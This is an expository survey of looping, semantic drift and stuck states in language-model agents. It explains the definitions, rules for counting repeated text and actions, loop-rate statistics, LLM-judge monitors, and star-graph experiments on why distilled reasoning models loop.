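# Looping, semantic drift and stuck states in language-model agents on multi-step reasoning tasks

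## What looping, drift and stuck states are

Looping, semantic drift and stuck states are three ways a language model can fail at a long task while still producing output. A looping model repeats the same sentence, the same argument in new words, or the same action with the same result. A drifting model moves away from the task in its instructions. A stuck model makes no progress, whether or not it repeats anything. These failures occur when a model reasons in text, for example to solve a mathematics problem, and when it works as an agent that also runs commands, opens files or searches the web.

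Looping, drift and stuck states can all occur without triggering an error message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify every mistake in a large set of failed agent runs. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so someone watching only the latest output would have had little reason to intervene.

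### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works in steps. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a fairly typical example, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its cycle. The software assembles a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call.

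Most agents also write some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. The sequence of thought, action and observation comes from ReAct, a 2023 method that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes as still the dominant pattern. A *step* is one action and the resulting observation, and a *run* is one complete attempt at a task.

The software around the model is called the *harness*. According to Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, it executes tool calls, manages the history, enforces safety rules and saves the session. The harness usually sets a budget too. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists turn limits, timeouts, retry limits and spending caps as the common kinds. The budget matters because a looping model may never write the closing message, and then only the budget ends the run.

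Inside each step the model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token from them. The *temperature* t controls how random the pick is. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. A model that has started to repeat a passage then can't escape by randomly sampling a less likely token.

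A model's *context window* is the limit on how much text it can take in at once, including both what it reads and what it writes. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. The usual remedy is *context compression*, in which the harness replaces the history with something shorter, usually a summary, and the agent continues from that. *Distillation* means training a smaller model, the student, on text written by a larger one, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several small reasoning models this way from its large model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students built on Qwen2.5, another family of open models, learned from about 800,000 samples that R1 had helped to produce. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that students can loop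 far more than their teachers.

### The failures in one small run

Suppose a shop's billing program has two files, prices.py, which adds up the prices, and checkout.py, which prints the bill. A test checks the bill for three items at 10 euros each with a 10% discount. The total should be 27.00 but comes out as 24.30, because both files apply the discount. An agent with the task "make the failing test pass" could finish in five steps: run the test, open checkout.py, open prices.py, delete one of the two discounts, and run the test again.

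The same run can go wrong if the model enters a *text loop*, repeating the same passage over and over. After the first test, the model starts its chain of thought with "The total should be 27. Let me check the discount." It then repeats those two sentences until it reaches the output limit, so the agent never gets to a second action.

In a *semantic loop*, the model keeps restating the same idea in different words. For example, a model debugging a discount calculation might reason that 30 less a tenth is 27, then that 0.9 times 30 is 27, then that three items at 9 each after the discount cost 27. It then considers whether the test's expected value is right and starts over. Each calculation is correct, but none of them helps find the bug. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) describes this pattern as varied output that keeps returning to the same conceptual territory.

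One kind of loop can turn into another. Pipis and colleagues ran OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small distilled model, with greedy decoding on a problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. The problem was to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order, then sort the words and find the probability that the last one contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept re-deriving that each word is a sorted pair, which is a semantic loop. When it turned to the pairs containing G, it began repeating a single statement and never stopped.

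An *action loop* is an action repeated in the same situation with the same result. For example, our agent reads checkout.py, then reads it again in the next step and learns nothing new because the file hasn't changed. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whose task was to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server and got back the one at row 3, column 0. It repeated the search twice and got the same answer each time because it had not yet marked that server as visited. It did mark the server later in the run, which shows that a loop can occur in the middle of otherwise useful work.

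In *semantic drift*, an agent's reasoning or actions move away from the task. The agent opens checkout.py to look for the bug and notices that amounts sometimes print with one decimal place. It fixes the formatting, adds a currency symbol, writes an option for other currencies and then documents the option. The code may be good, but the test still returns 24.30. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find the tools they need in a large collection, agents often made partial progress, then left every valid path to the solution and failed to return. Frequently, the agent had already retrieved a useful tool but did not pick it or go back to it.

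Finally, the agent can keep working on the right test without making progress. It reinstalls the testing library, clears a cache, renames a variable and changes how the program rounds, never repeating an action. This is a *stuck state*, a stretch of the run with no progress towards the goal, but without a loop. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) includes an automatic warning for a similar case. When several successive stretches of a run resemble each other, the agent receives a message that its actions "are not necessarily identical" but may amount to investigation, editing or checking without enough progress.

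### Where they overlap

A loop is one kind of stuck state, because an agent that reopens an unchanged file for the tenth time is making no progress. An agent can also be stuck without looping, like the one with the reinstalled library.

Drift is harder to classify because an agent that drifts may never repeat itself and may be getting things done by ordinary standards. It is stuck only relative to the original task, since the new currency option is progress towards something nobody requested. Drift and looping can also occur in the same run. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which web agents with long interaction histories failed mainly because they lost track of the objective and fell into unproductive loops. Earlier, Li (2024) treated these as separate problems in *Focused ReAct*, proposing to restate the question when an agent loses sight of it and to stop early when an agent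 repeats an action.

Definitions of these states vary. Khan and Khan sort an agent's behaviour into four states: on track, looping, drifting and stuck. They use "stuck" only for a lack of progress that comes with signs of decline, such as shorter responses or more expressions of uncertainty. The agent that confidently reinstalls its testing library does not clearly fit any of these states, because it isn't declining, off topic or really repeating itself. The broader sense of "stuck", any stretch without progress, covers this case but makes loops a subset of stuck states. Khan and Khan merged looping, drifting and stuck into a single "degraded" label to train an automatic detector, because they had few training examples.

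A program can find text loops and action loops by comparing strings. To find semantic loops, drift or stuck states that involve no repetition, a person or a model has to judge what the text means and what would count as progress. This difference affects how much any published rate can be trusted.

### Repetition that helps

Repetition is often good practice. An agent that has started a slow job on a server has to check more than once whether it is done, and a programmer reruns a test after every edit. Chen and colleagues do not count a repeated call as a loop if it returns a new observation. They tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems recast as tool-use tasks. The agent used greedy decoding, had at most 30 rounds per task and summarised its history beyond 4,096 tokens. Of its repeated calls, 29.9% returned something new, and a harness that banned repeated calls would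 have blocked those too. For this reason, *AgentLoop* (2026), a design for a control layer around agents, treats redundancy as one signal in deciding whether the agent should continue, and still lets the agent use the same tool again.

A repeated call can be useful even when it returns an identical result. Suppose the agent in the billing example edits prices.py, reruns the test and gets 24.30 again. A strict comparison of calls and outputs would mark the rerun as a repeat, but the agent has learned that its edit did not work. Similarly, if a server returns "not ready" three times in a row, the agent learns from each check that it is still not ready. The definition of an action loop above includes the words "in the same situation" because an edit or a wait changes the situation.

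Checking a calculation is the hardest behavior to distinguish from looping. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, reproduces a passage in which R1-Zero, an early version of the model, is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation with the same squaring step. Those lines alone don't show whether this was a sensible second look or the start of a semantic loop. It was a check if it led to a confirmation or a correction and the reasoning then moved on. DeepSeek had good reason to want such checks, since R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over its training, while its responses grew longer and included more reflection and verification.

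### Repetition before and after reasoning models

Language models produced repetitive output long before they were used as agents. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's 762-million-parameter GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 openings of web pages for at most 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% of human texts. They also found that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred, and *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) described the same self-reinforcement for whole sentences. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. In the output of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 47.79% of adjacent word pairs had already occurred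 in the same text. Further training on instructions and answers with little repetition lowered this to 15.08%, while a more repetitive instruction set raised it to 54.10%. Larger models also repeated themselves less, though the gains shrank with size. By then the problem seemed partly solved, and Pipis and colleagues confirm that several ordinary instruction-trained models loop little. Severe looping returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and rechecking. Every open reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature. DeepSeek tells users of R1 to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hosting company Together AI passes on a recommended temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower settings can collapse the reasoning, though it is unclear whether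 this refers to looping.

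## How repeated text and repeated actions are counted

Chen and colleagues counted repetition in one set of agent runs under five definitions. The agent was Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, with greedy decoding, its full history and at most 30 rounds per task. The share of tasks with some repetition ranged from 3.3% to 75.7%, depending on the definition. A loop rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule. Rules differ in whether they compare text or actions, and in how much repetition they count as a loop.

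### Repeated text

Pipis and colleagues detect text loops with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. If c(g) is the number of times the n-gram g occurs in a response, the response counts as looping when

max c(g) ≥ k, over all n-grams g in the response

For reasoning models, n = 30 and k = 20, so at least one 30-token sequence has to occur 20 times or more. For ordinary instruction-trained models, k is only 10 because their responses are shorter.

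The rule detects short loops sooner than long ones. If a model repeats a passage of m tokens word for word, the same 30-token sequence returns every m tokens, and its 20th copy ends after 19m + 30 tokens. A repeated 10-token sentence reaches the threshold after 220 tokens, and a repeated 500-token derivation after 9,530. Pipis and colleagues capped responses at 30,000 tokens, so a model could repeat a 1,600-token passage for an entire response without meeting their definition.

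The measured rate of looping depends heavily on the thresholds. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, 30% of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses counted as looping under the standard rule. When Pipis and colleagues required only ten copies of a ten-token sequence, the figure rose to 84%. For its teacher, QwQ-32B, the figure rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, where the repeated text was, for example, an algebraic expression that the model needed several times.

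Tightening the rule has a smaller effect, but it reverses the order of two models in the figures from Pipis and colleagues, who describe the order as unchanged. When the required number of copies rises from 20 to 60, the looping rate for DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model falls from 37% to 22%, while OpenThinker3-1.5B's falls only from 30% to 27%. This may be because the larger model repeats longer passages or starts repeating later, which leaves room for fewer copies before the token limit.

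Reading the extra flags shows how many false alarms a looser rule would add, but not how many loops the strict rule misses. Those it misses are probably loops whose wording changes. In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B was counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started over and repeated essentially the same mistake five more times in varying words. This is a semantic loop, but it contains far fewer than 20 identical copies of any text. The response meets the definition only because the model later got stuck repeating a single line.

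Word overlap is a looser test. If A and B are the sets of words in two consecutive steps, their *Jaccard similarity* is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. It runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same vocabulary. Khan and Khan include a Jaccard measure of repetition in the evaluation of their agent monitor.

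The measure is easy to compute but has little to do with meaning. "30 less a tenth is 27" and "0.9 times 30 is 27" make the same point but share only three of eight distinct words, for a similarity of 0.38. "The total is 24.30, so the test fails" and "The total is 27.00, so the test passes" report opposite results but share five of nine, for a similarity of 0.56. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the restatement and flag the step where the agent solved the task.

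### Repeated actions

For actions, Chen and colleagues compare each step with every earlier step in the run. Let aₜ be the tool call at step t, ignoring differences in spacing and in the order of the arguments, and let oₜ be the output it returns. Then

sₜ = 1 if aₜ = aᵢ and oₜ = oᵢ for some earlier step i, and sₜ = 0 otherwise

A step with sₜ = 1 is a repeat, and a run with at least one repeat is a looping run. The step being repeated can be any distance back, so cycles count as well as immediate repeats.

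The outputs have to match byte for byte, so the rule would miss a repeated test run if the test runner printed how long the test took, such as 0.41 seconds on one run and 0.43 on the next. Chen and colleagues tried some variants of the rule while collecting training examples of repeats that the agent later broke out of. In one set of runs, their standard rule found 9,403. Treating outputs as equal when they were at least 90% similar gave 10,265, and comparing the calls as raw strings gave 9,294. These choices made little difference on CodeGym, where the outputs are clean, but they could matter much more for server logs full of timestamps.

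A second approach asks whether the agent has taken the same action in the same state before. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, use it in LoopRoute, a program that passes control from a fast decision model to a language model when the fast one gets stuck. They reduce the current situation to a state key k, such as the room, the inventory and the latest response. If N(k, a) is the number of times the agent has already taken action a in state k, LoopRoute intervenes when

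N(k, a) ≥ 2

Under this rule, the first two attempts don't count as repeats, but the third does. An agent that reads each of 20 unchanged files twice would have a repeated-step share of 50% under Chen and colleagues' rule and 0% under this one.

The result also depends on what goes into the key. Yu and colleagues leave out the step number and the history, because those change even when an agent is looping. Their keys and counters differ between benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the counts reset when the agent confirms something new, such as the location of an object. In their other two benchmarks, the counts continue for the whole run.

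In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) looked for loops directly in language models' attempts at a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts and at most 20 moves. They defined a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in an attempt. The rule ignores what the actions returned, so a sequence that failed once and worked later still counts as a loop. Because there are so few possible actions, an agent that picked parts at random for all 20 moves would produce at least one loop more often than not.

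Other definitions require the action to have failed. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in environments whose rules the agents have to discover, such as which lights control which others. It plots success against a loop ratio and describes the loops as invalid operations that a model repeats despite negative feedback. This definition leaves out an agent that keeps rereading a file, since opening a file works every time.

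Agent frameworks need rules that can be applied while the agent is running. OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents, has a stuck detector. According to Chen and colleagues, it reacts when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row, although elsewhere in their paper they write "four or more times". This rule is only part of the detector, in which Khan and Khan count five patterns, all based on fixed rules. They describe LangGraph, another framework, as only counting steps, with a default limit of 25.

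### One run under several rules

Suppose the agent with the billing program takes the ten steps below. The edit in step 9 changes how the program rounds the total but leaves both discounts in place. For the state–action count, the state is the current contents of the two files. The word overlap compares each command with the one before it, with a cut-off of one third.

| Step | Action | Output | Exact repeat | Third time or more in the same state | Word overlap |
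|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run test | 24.30, fails | | | |
| 2 | open checkout.py | its text | | | |
| 3 | open prices.py | its text | | | yes |
| 4 | open checkout.py | same text | yes | | yes |
| 5 | open prices.py | same text | yes | | yes |
| 6 | open checkout.py | same text | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | open prices.py | same text | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | open checkout.py | same text | yes | yes | yes |
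| 9 | edit prices.py | saved | | | |
| 10 | run test | 24.30, fails | yes | | |
| Total | | | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The exact-repeat rule flags step 10, a useful rerun after an edit. The state–action count does not flag step 10, but it also misses steps 4 and 5, where the agent reread unchanged files. If the state were the latest output, the count would flag only steps 7 and 8, because the agent first opened checkout.py after a test result, not after reading prices.py.

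Word overlap also flags six steps, but a different set of six. "Open checkout.py" and "open prices.py" share one of their three distinct words, so every switch between the files reaches the cut-off, including step 3, when the agent first reads prices.py. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 would remove every flag.

The other rules give different answers on whether the run contains a loop. Zenkri and Brock's rule finds the sequence checkout, prices, checkout in steps 2 to 4 and again in steps 6 to 8. A rule that counts only immediate repeats of an action finds nothing, because the agent alternates. There is also no loop under Xu and colleagues' description, because every command works. The two wordings of the OpenHands rule give opposite answers, because the agent opens checkout.py four times with the same result but never twice in a row. The run has far too little text to contain the 20 copies that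 the n-gram rule requires.

### Five rules on the same real runs

Chen and colleagues' comparison shows the same disagreement in real data. Qwen3-8B attempted 300 CodeGym tasks under the same settings, either with its full history or with the history summarised beyond 4,096 tokens.

| What counts as repetition | Tasks, full history | Tasks, summarised | Actions, full history | Actions, summarised |
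|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same output | 28.6% | 57.0% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Same tool with different arguments, where the output is identical or the arguments barely change | 75.7% | 77.9% | 46.7% | 34.3% |
| Arguments that alternate A, B, A within three calls | 3.3% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| A different action that returns output already in the context | 52.3% | 56.3% | 21.1% | 22.5% |
| Same call, new output | 30.0% | 39.2% | 8.9% | 10.7% |

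With summarising, exact repeats almost quadruple as a share of this agent's actions, but near-duplicates (second row) become less common, so whether the agent becomes more repetitive depends on the measure. Alternation like that in the billing example is rare here.

Chen and colleagues chose exact repetition as their definition because compression increased it the most. That suits a study of compression, but exact repetition is not necessarily the best sign of failure. With the full history, the odds of failing were 1.62 times as high for tasks with an exact repeat as for tasks without one. The ratio was 2.00 for repeated calls that returned something new, which Chen and colleagues call productive, so new output evidently does not guarantee progress. The ratio for near-duplicates was 0.68, so tasks with them failed less often than tasks without them. These ratios do not isolate the effect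 of repetition, because an agent on a harder task may take more steps and so have more chances to repeat itself.

Even under a single counting rule, the loop rate can depend on whether refused calls are included. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result with a warning. With summarised history, the loop rate was 46.7% if refused calls counted and 5.7% if only executed calls did. The agent tried to repeat a call about as often as before, in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it.

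Another choice is whether to count a repeat when the original call is no longer in the agent's context. Of the runs with summarised history and no blocker, 57.3% contained an exact repeat, but only 25.2% repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. The higher figure measures wasted work, while the lower one comes closer to measuring how often the model fails to use information in its context.

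### Loop rate and repeated-step share

Studies report either the share of runs that loop or the share of steps that are repeats. For N runs, where run i has Tᵢ steps and Rᵢ of them are repeats,

loop rate = (number of runs with Rᵢ ≥ 1) / N

repeated-step share = Σ Rᵢ / Σ Tᵢ

The loop rate depends heavily on how long the runs are. If each step has an independent probability p of being a repeat, the probability that a run of T steps contains at least one is

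1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If each step has an independent 2% chance of being a repeat, about 26% of 15-step runs and 87% of 100-step runs will contain at least one repeat. The expected share of repeated steps is 2% in both cases. If the loop rate is the share of runs with at least one repeat, a benchmark with longer tasks can therefore produce a much higher loop rate even if the agent is no more likely to repeat a step.

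Two agents with the same loop rate can also have very different repeated-step shares. Suppose both loop in 20% of their 50-step runs. If one repeats a single step in each looping run and the other repeats 40, their repeated-step shares across all runs are 0.4% and 16%.

One problem with the repeated-step share is that long runs dominate it. If nine runs of 10 steps have no repeats and one run of 100 steps has 90, the loop rate is 10%, but the repeated-step share is 90 out of 190, or 47%. Averaging the ten separate shares would give 9%.

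The share of tasks that contain a repeat can be lower or higher than the share of steps that are repeats. Yu and colleagues tested Jev, a decision model that scores the permitted actions and picks one without writing any reasoning, with a limit of 100 actions per task. In MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, 64% of tasks contained a repeat under their state–action rule, but 84% of all steps were repeats. The 61 failed runs all reached the limit and accounted for about 93% of the steps. In ALFWorld, where more of the tasks succeeded, 33% of tasks contained a repeat and 28% of steps were repeats.

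Repeats cluster in some runs instead of occurring independently. With summarised history, 24.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps on CodeGym were exact repeats, and its runs averaged 15 steps. If the repeats were spread at random, more than 98% of 15-step runs would contain at least one. The actual loop rate was 57.3%, and runs that looped had 6.5 repeats on average.

Repeats also become more common as a run goes on. Chen and colleagues found that 4.1% of the first five steps were repeats, compared with 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. Selection may explain part of this increase, since an agent that is doing well often finishes before step 16. Either way, the formula with a constant p is only a rough guide. It is fairer to compare two agents on runs of similar length, as Chen and colleagues do when they test their training method. For the untrained agent, the loop rate was 33.2% in runs of 6 to 10 steps and 69.1%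 in runs of 11 to 20.

### Language-model judges and human readers

None of these counts can detect an argument that the agent repeats in new words. Khan and Khan use a language model as a judge to do this. The judge reads the agent's three most recent steps and labels them on track, looping, drifting or stuck. It also gives a one-sentence reason and, if needed, guidance for the agent. The judge runs after every second step, at temperature 0.3 and with a limit of 80 tokens. The agent was Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, run at temperature 1.0 for six steps per run.

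A judge with such a short window can still miss a cycle. In the billing run, the window would cover steps 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, then 6 to 8. Each time, the agent opens checkout.py, then prices.py, then checkout.py again, which could look like a reasonable second check. No single window includes all four times the agent opens checkout.py. After step 10, the window would contain a file read, an edit and a test, which looks like normal work.

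The judge in this study was also the same model as the agent, so it may miss the same errors, such as circular arguments. Khan and Khan list this as a limitation. They trained their separate detector, which reads the model's internal activations, on only 35 examples with what they call proxy labels. A good score on those examples shows agreement with the proxy labels, which may differ from a careful human reader's labels.

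Human labels are more direct but take longer to produce. Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and assigned each one or more causes. They found repeated invalid actions in 13 runs (28%), poor exploration in 38 and memory problems in 27. Because they read only failed runs, the 28% doesn't measure how often the agent loops across all runs, or how often it repeats itself and still succeeds. Testing an automatic rule properly would require human labels for both successful and failed runs, including runs the rule did not flag.

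## How a chain of thought enters a loop and stays in it

Pipis and colleagues propose two explanations for how a text loop starts. Both depend on errors in learning, meaning differences between the model's probabilities and those of its training text. Their main evidence for such errors is that distilled students often loop far more than their teachers, which shouldn't happen if the students had copied the teachers perfectly.

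One explanation for looping is that a step forward is hard to learn, so the model takes an easy step back instead. The other is that the model keeps making the same small errors, so it returns to the same wrong idea.

### An easy step back can beat a hard step forward

Suppose a model is partway through a proof. It can write the next step or restate a fact it has already established. Restating is easy to learn because it works in much the same way in every proof, while the right next step depends on the problem. A model that can't work out the right next step spreads its probability over several candidates.

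Pipis and colleagues make this precise in their Proposition 3.1. Suppose the training text contains n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the teacher takes a particular step forward, aᵢ, with probability 1 − p and an easy step back, a₀, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the step back and qᵢ for each step forward. Its average training loss is

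ℓ = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

Training minimises this loss, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. At the minimum, p / q₀ has to equal (1 − p) / (n qᵢ) for every i, which gives

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

The student therefore learns the right probability for the easy step and divides the rest equally among the hard ones.

If a teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3, and the student can't distinguish between two forward routes, the student gives each route 0.35. Under greedy decoding it still moves forward, although it may pick the wrong route. With three routes, each gets about 0.23, which is less than 0.3, so the student goes back. It then reaches the same decision with the same probabilities and goes back again, forever. In general, the student loops when n > (1 − p) / p, where n is the number of indistinguishable routes and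 p is the teacher's probability of going back. The teacher would never loop here under greedy decoding, because it gives the correct step more than twice the probability of going back.

The proposition also explains why temperature matters. With five routes, the student assigns each a probability of 0.14. At temperature 1 it goes back 30% of the time, the same as the teacher. At temperature 0.5 it goes back 48% of the time, at 0.2 about 90%, and at zero always. A higher temperature helps the student leave the loop but doesn't help it choose a route, so even at temperature 1 only one in five of its forward moves is on the right one.

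The proof treats each step as a single choice, whereas a language model writes a step token by token. Pipis and colleagues respond that the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training on tokens also trains the probabilities of whole passages. That is true of training, but greedy decoding still compares individual tokens rather than whole passages. If the restatement began with "So" and every other candidate step began with "Suppose", the model would give "Suppose" a probability of 0.7 and choose it. The proof therefore applies most directly when the candidate steps start with different words.

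### The star-graph experiments

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained models on a task in which each step is exactly one token. The task uses a *star graph*, which has a root with several separate paths leading out of it. Their main version has five paths of length four, plus a start node that connects only to the root. The goal is at the end of one path. The model receives the list of connections, the start and the goal, and must write out a walk from start to goal.

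At every node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Every node except the root has only one way forward. At the root, the model has to pick the one of five connections that leads to the goal, which is very hard to learn from examples. The model, a Transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) with about 85 million parameters, was trained from scratch on two million walks.

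A student that used only its current node would alternate between the start and the root forever, since 0.14 is less than 0.3. A Transformer has access to the whole walk so far, so it could in principle detect the repetition and do something else, but it mostly didn't. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal on 5.48% of new graphs, compared with 20% for choosing one of the five paths at random. Many walks alternated between the start and the root until they reached the token limit.

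Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%. The training walks never included a wrong path, so the model had learned to take the same path again after every reset. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained another model on walks that also explored wrong paths. At the root, these walks took the correct path with probability 0.5, one of the wrong paths with probability 0.2, and the jump back with probability 0.3. At temperature 1, this model reached the goal about 72% of the time, whereas a perfect learner would almost always reach it within the same token limit. The model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" because it reduces the looping but doesn't correct the model's wrong probabilities.

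Looping also depended on how hard the decision at the root was. With paths of length two instead of four, the 85-million-parameter model learned the right choice and did not loop under greedy decoding, but smaller models still looped. In a version with a larger set of node labels, a one-layer model jumped from the root back to the start about 53 times per graph and a two-layer model about 10 times, while the full twelve-layer model never did. This fits the observation that small reasoning models loop more than large ones from the same family.

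The small models also overestimated the probability of the easy step, which they should have learned correctly according to the proposition. In their greedy walks, the average probability of jumping back from the root was 0.53 for the one-layer model and 0.36 for the two-layer model, compared with 0.3 in the training walks. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn simple and frequent actions first, but did not test this.

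### Small errors that persist

The second explanation does not require a hard step. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one follows a random path from the root to its end, then returns to the root if the goal isn't there. The right probability for each path is then 0.2, so there is nothing difficult to work out.

The trained model came close, with errors of perhaps 0.05 in either direction. But if it gives one path 0.23 and the others slightly less, greedy decoding picks that path. If the goal isn't there, the model returns to the root, and if the same path is still ahead, the model picks it again. The loop would break if the errors changed at random between visits, but they mostly persisted. The model's top prediction was the same in 80.46% of pairs of consecutive visits to the root, compared with about 20% if the five paths were reshuffled at random each time.

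As a result, the model under greedy decoding took its most-visited path 11.84 times on average and reached the goal in 44.43% of cases. Accuracy rose to about 99% at every positive temperature tested. Raising the temperature is close to a complete fix here because the errors are small. A trip from the start to the end of a path covers six nodes and has a one in five chance of success, so a perfect learner needs about 30 tokens on average. The trained model averaged 29.56 tokens at temperature 1.

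The model may repeat a choice because it copies its earlier one from the text. Pipis and colleagues checked this by looking at the second most likely prediction, which greedy decoding never selects. That prediction also stayed the same in 60.29% of consecutive visits, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Some of the preference seems to come from the model's learned probabilities for that particular graph.

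The loops disappeared when the training walks favoured unvisited paths. A path's probability drops by 0.1 once the walk has visited it, and the unvisited paths share that 0.1 equally. After one failed attempt, the visited path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225. This gap is now larger than the model's typical error. Under greedy decoding, the model trained on these walks never revisited a path and always reached the goal.

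Hard steps and persistent errors can also combine to make a model repeat a path that has just failed. On a graph with ten paths, Pipis and colleagues had the training walks take the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A student model that can't yet tell the paths apart can still recognise one it has already tried. After trying a wrong path, it assigns that path a probability of 0.125 but can only divide the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, giving each about 0.097. The path that just failed is then the most likely single choice. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most-visited path 16.89 times on average and reached the goal in only 15% of cases, although the correct path was by far the most common in the training walks.

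### What the correction changed

The current version of the paper corrects an error in the handling of padding, the filler tokens that bring sequences to the same length. Several figures from the first version, published in December 2025, have changed considerably, all of them for the graph with five paths of length four.

| Measurement | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard choice at the root, with exploration: tokens at temperature 1 (perfect learner) | 105.5 (24.8) | 67.4 (24.6) |
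| Random choice at the root: tokens at temperature 1 (perfect learner) | 44.7 (27.7) | 29.56 (29.92) |
| Random choice: accuracy under greedy decoding | near 20% | 44.43% |
| Random choice: top prediction unchanged between visits | 96.7% | 80.46% |
| Random choice: second prediction unchanged | 76.7% | 60.29% |
| Training that favours new paths: top prediction unchanged | 61.6% | 0% |

The corrected version also uses 4,000 test graphs instead of 500 and a slightly different measure of agreement between visits, so the padding error may not account for every difference.

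Both explanations are still possible after the correction, but the evidence for a persistent built-in bias is weaker. In the first version, the model kept favoring visited paths even when its training discouraged them, and Pipis and colleagues interpreted this partly as a sign that the mechanism was robust. In the corrected version, this preference disappears under greedy decoding.

### From graphs to real reasoning

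A star graph has a short list of possible steps, and the right probability of each is known. In written mathematics, the right probabilities are unknown, the same step can be worded in countless ways, and it is hard to say which passages count as alternatives to each other. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure these probabilities precisely in real models and that several causes may act at once.

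Their closest test on real text uses two looping responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B to AIME problems, one about pairing twelve letters and the other about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. They cut each response at or near a loop and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from the same text, sampling 50 continuations of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens from each model. GPT-5 then judged how many made progress.

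| Where the text stops | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Eight-digit numbers, at the first contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Eight-digit numbers, in the final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The student gives useful next steps much less probability than the teacher does, as the hard-step explanation predicts. In the letter problem, for example, a useful step is to notice that if the last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters after G. The student instead kept restating that each word is in alphabetical order.

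The last two rows are less clear-cut. Under greedy decoding, the teacher also got stuck in all five of its continuations from the final loop, although it had solved the problem every time from the earlier cut. The two starting points differed by the text between them, in which the student repeated its mistake several times. A confused history can apparently cause a model to get stuck even if that model wouldn't have produced it. There were only two problems, both selected because the student looped on them, so this illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

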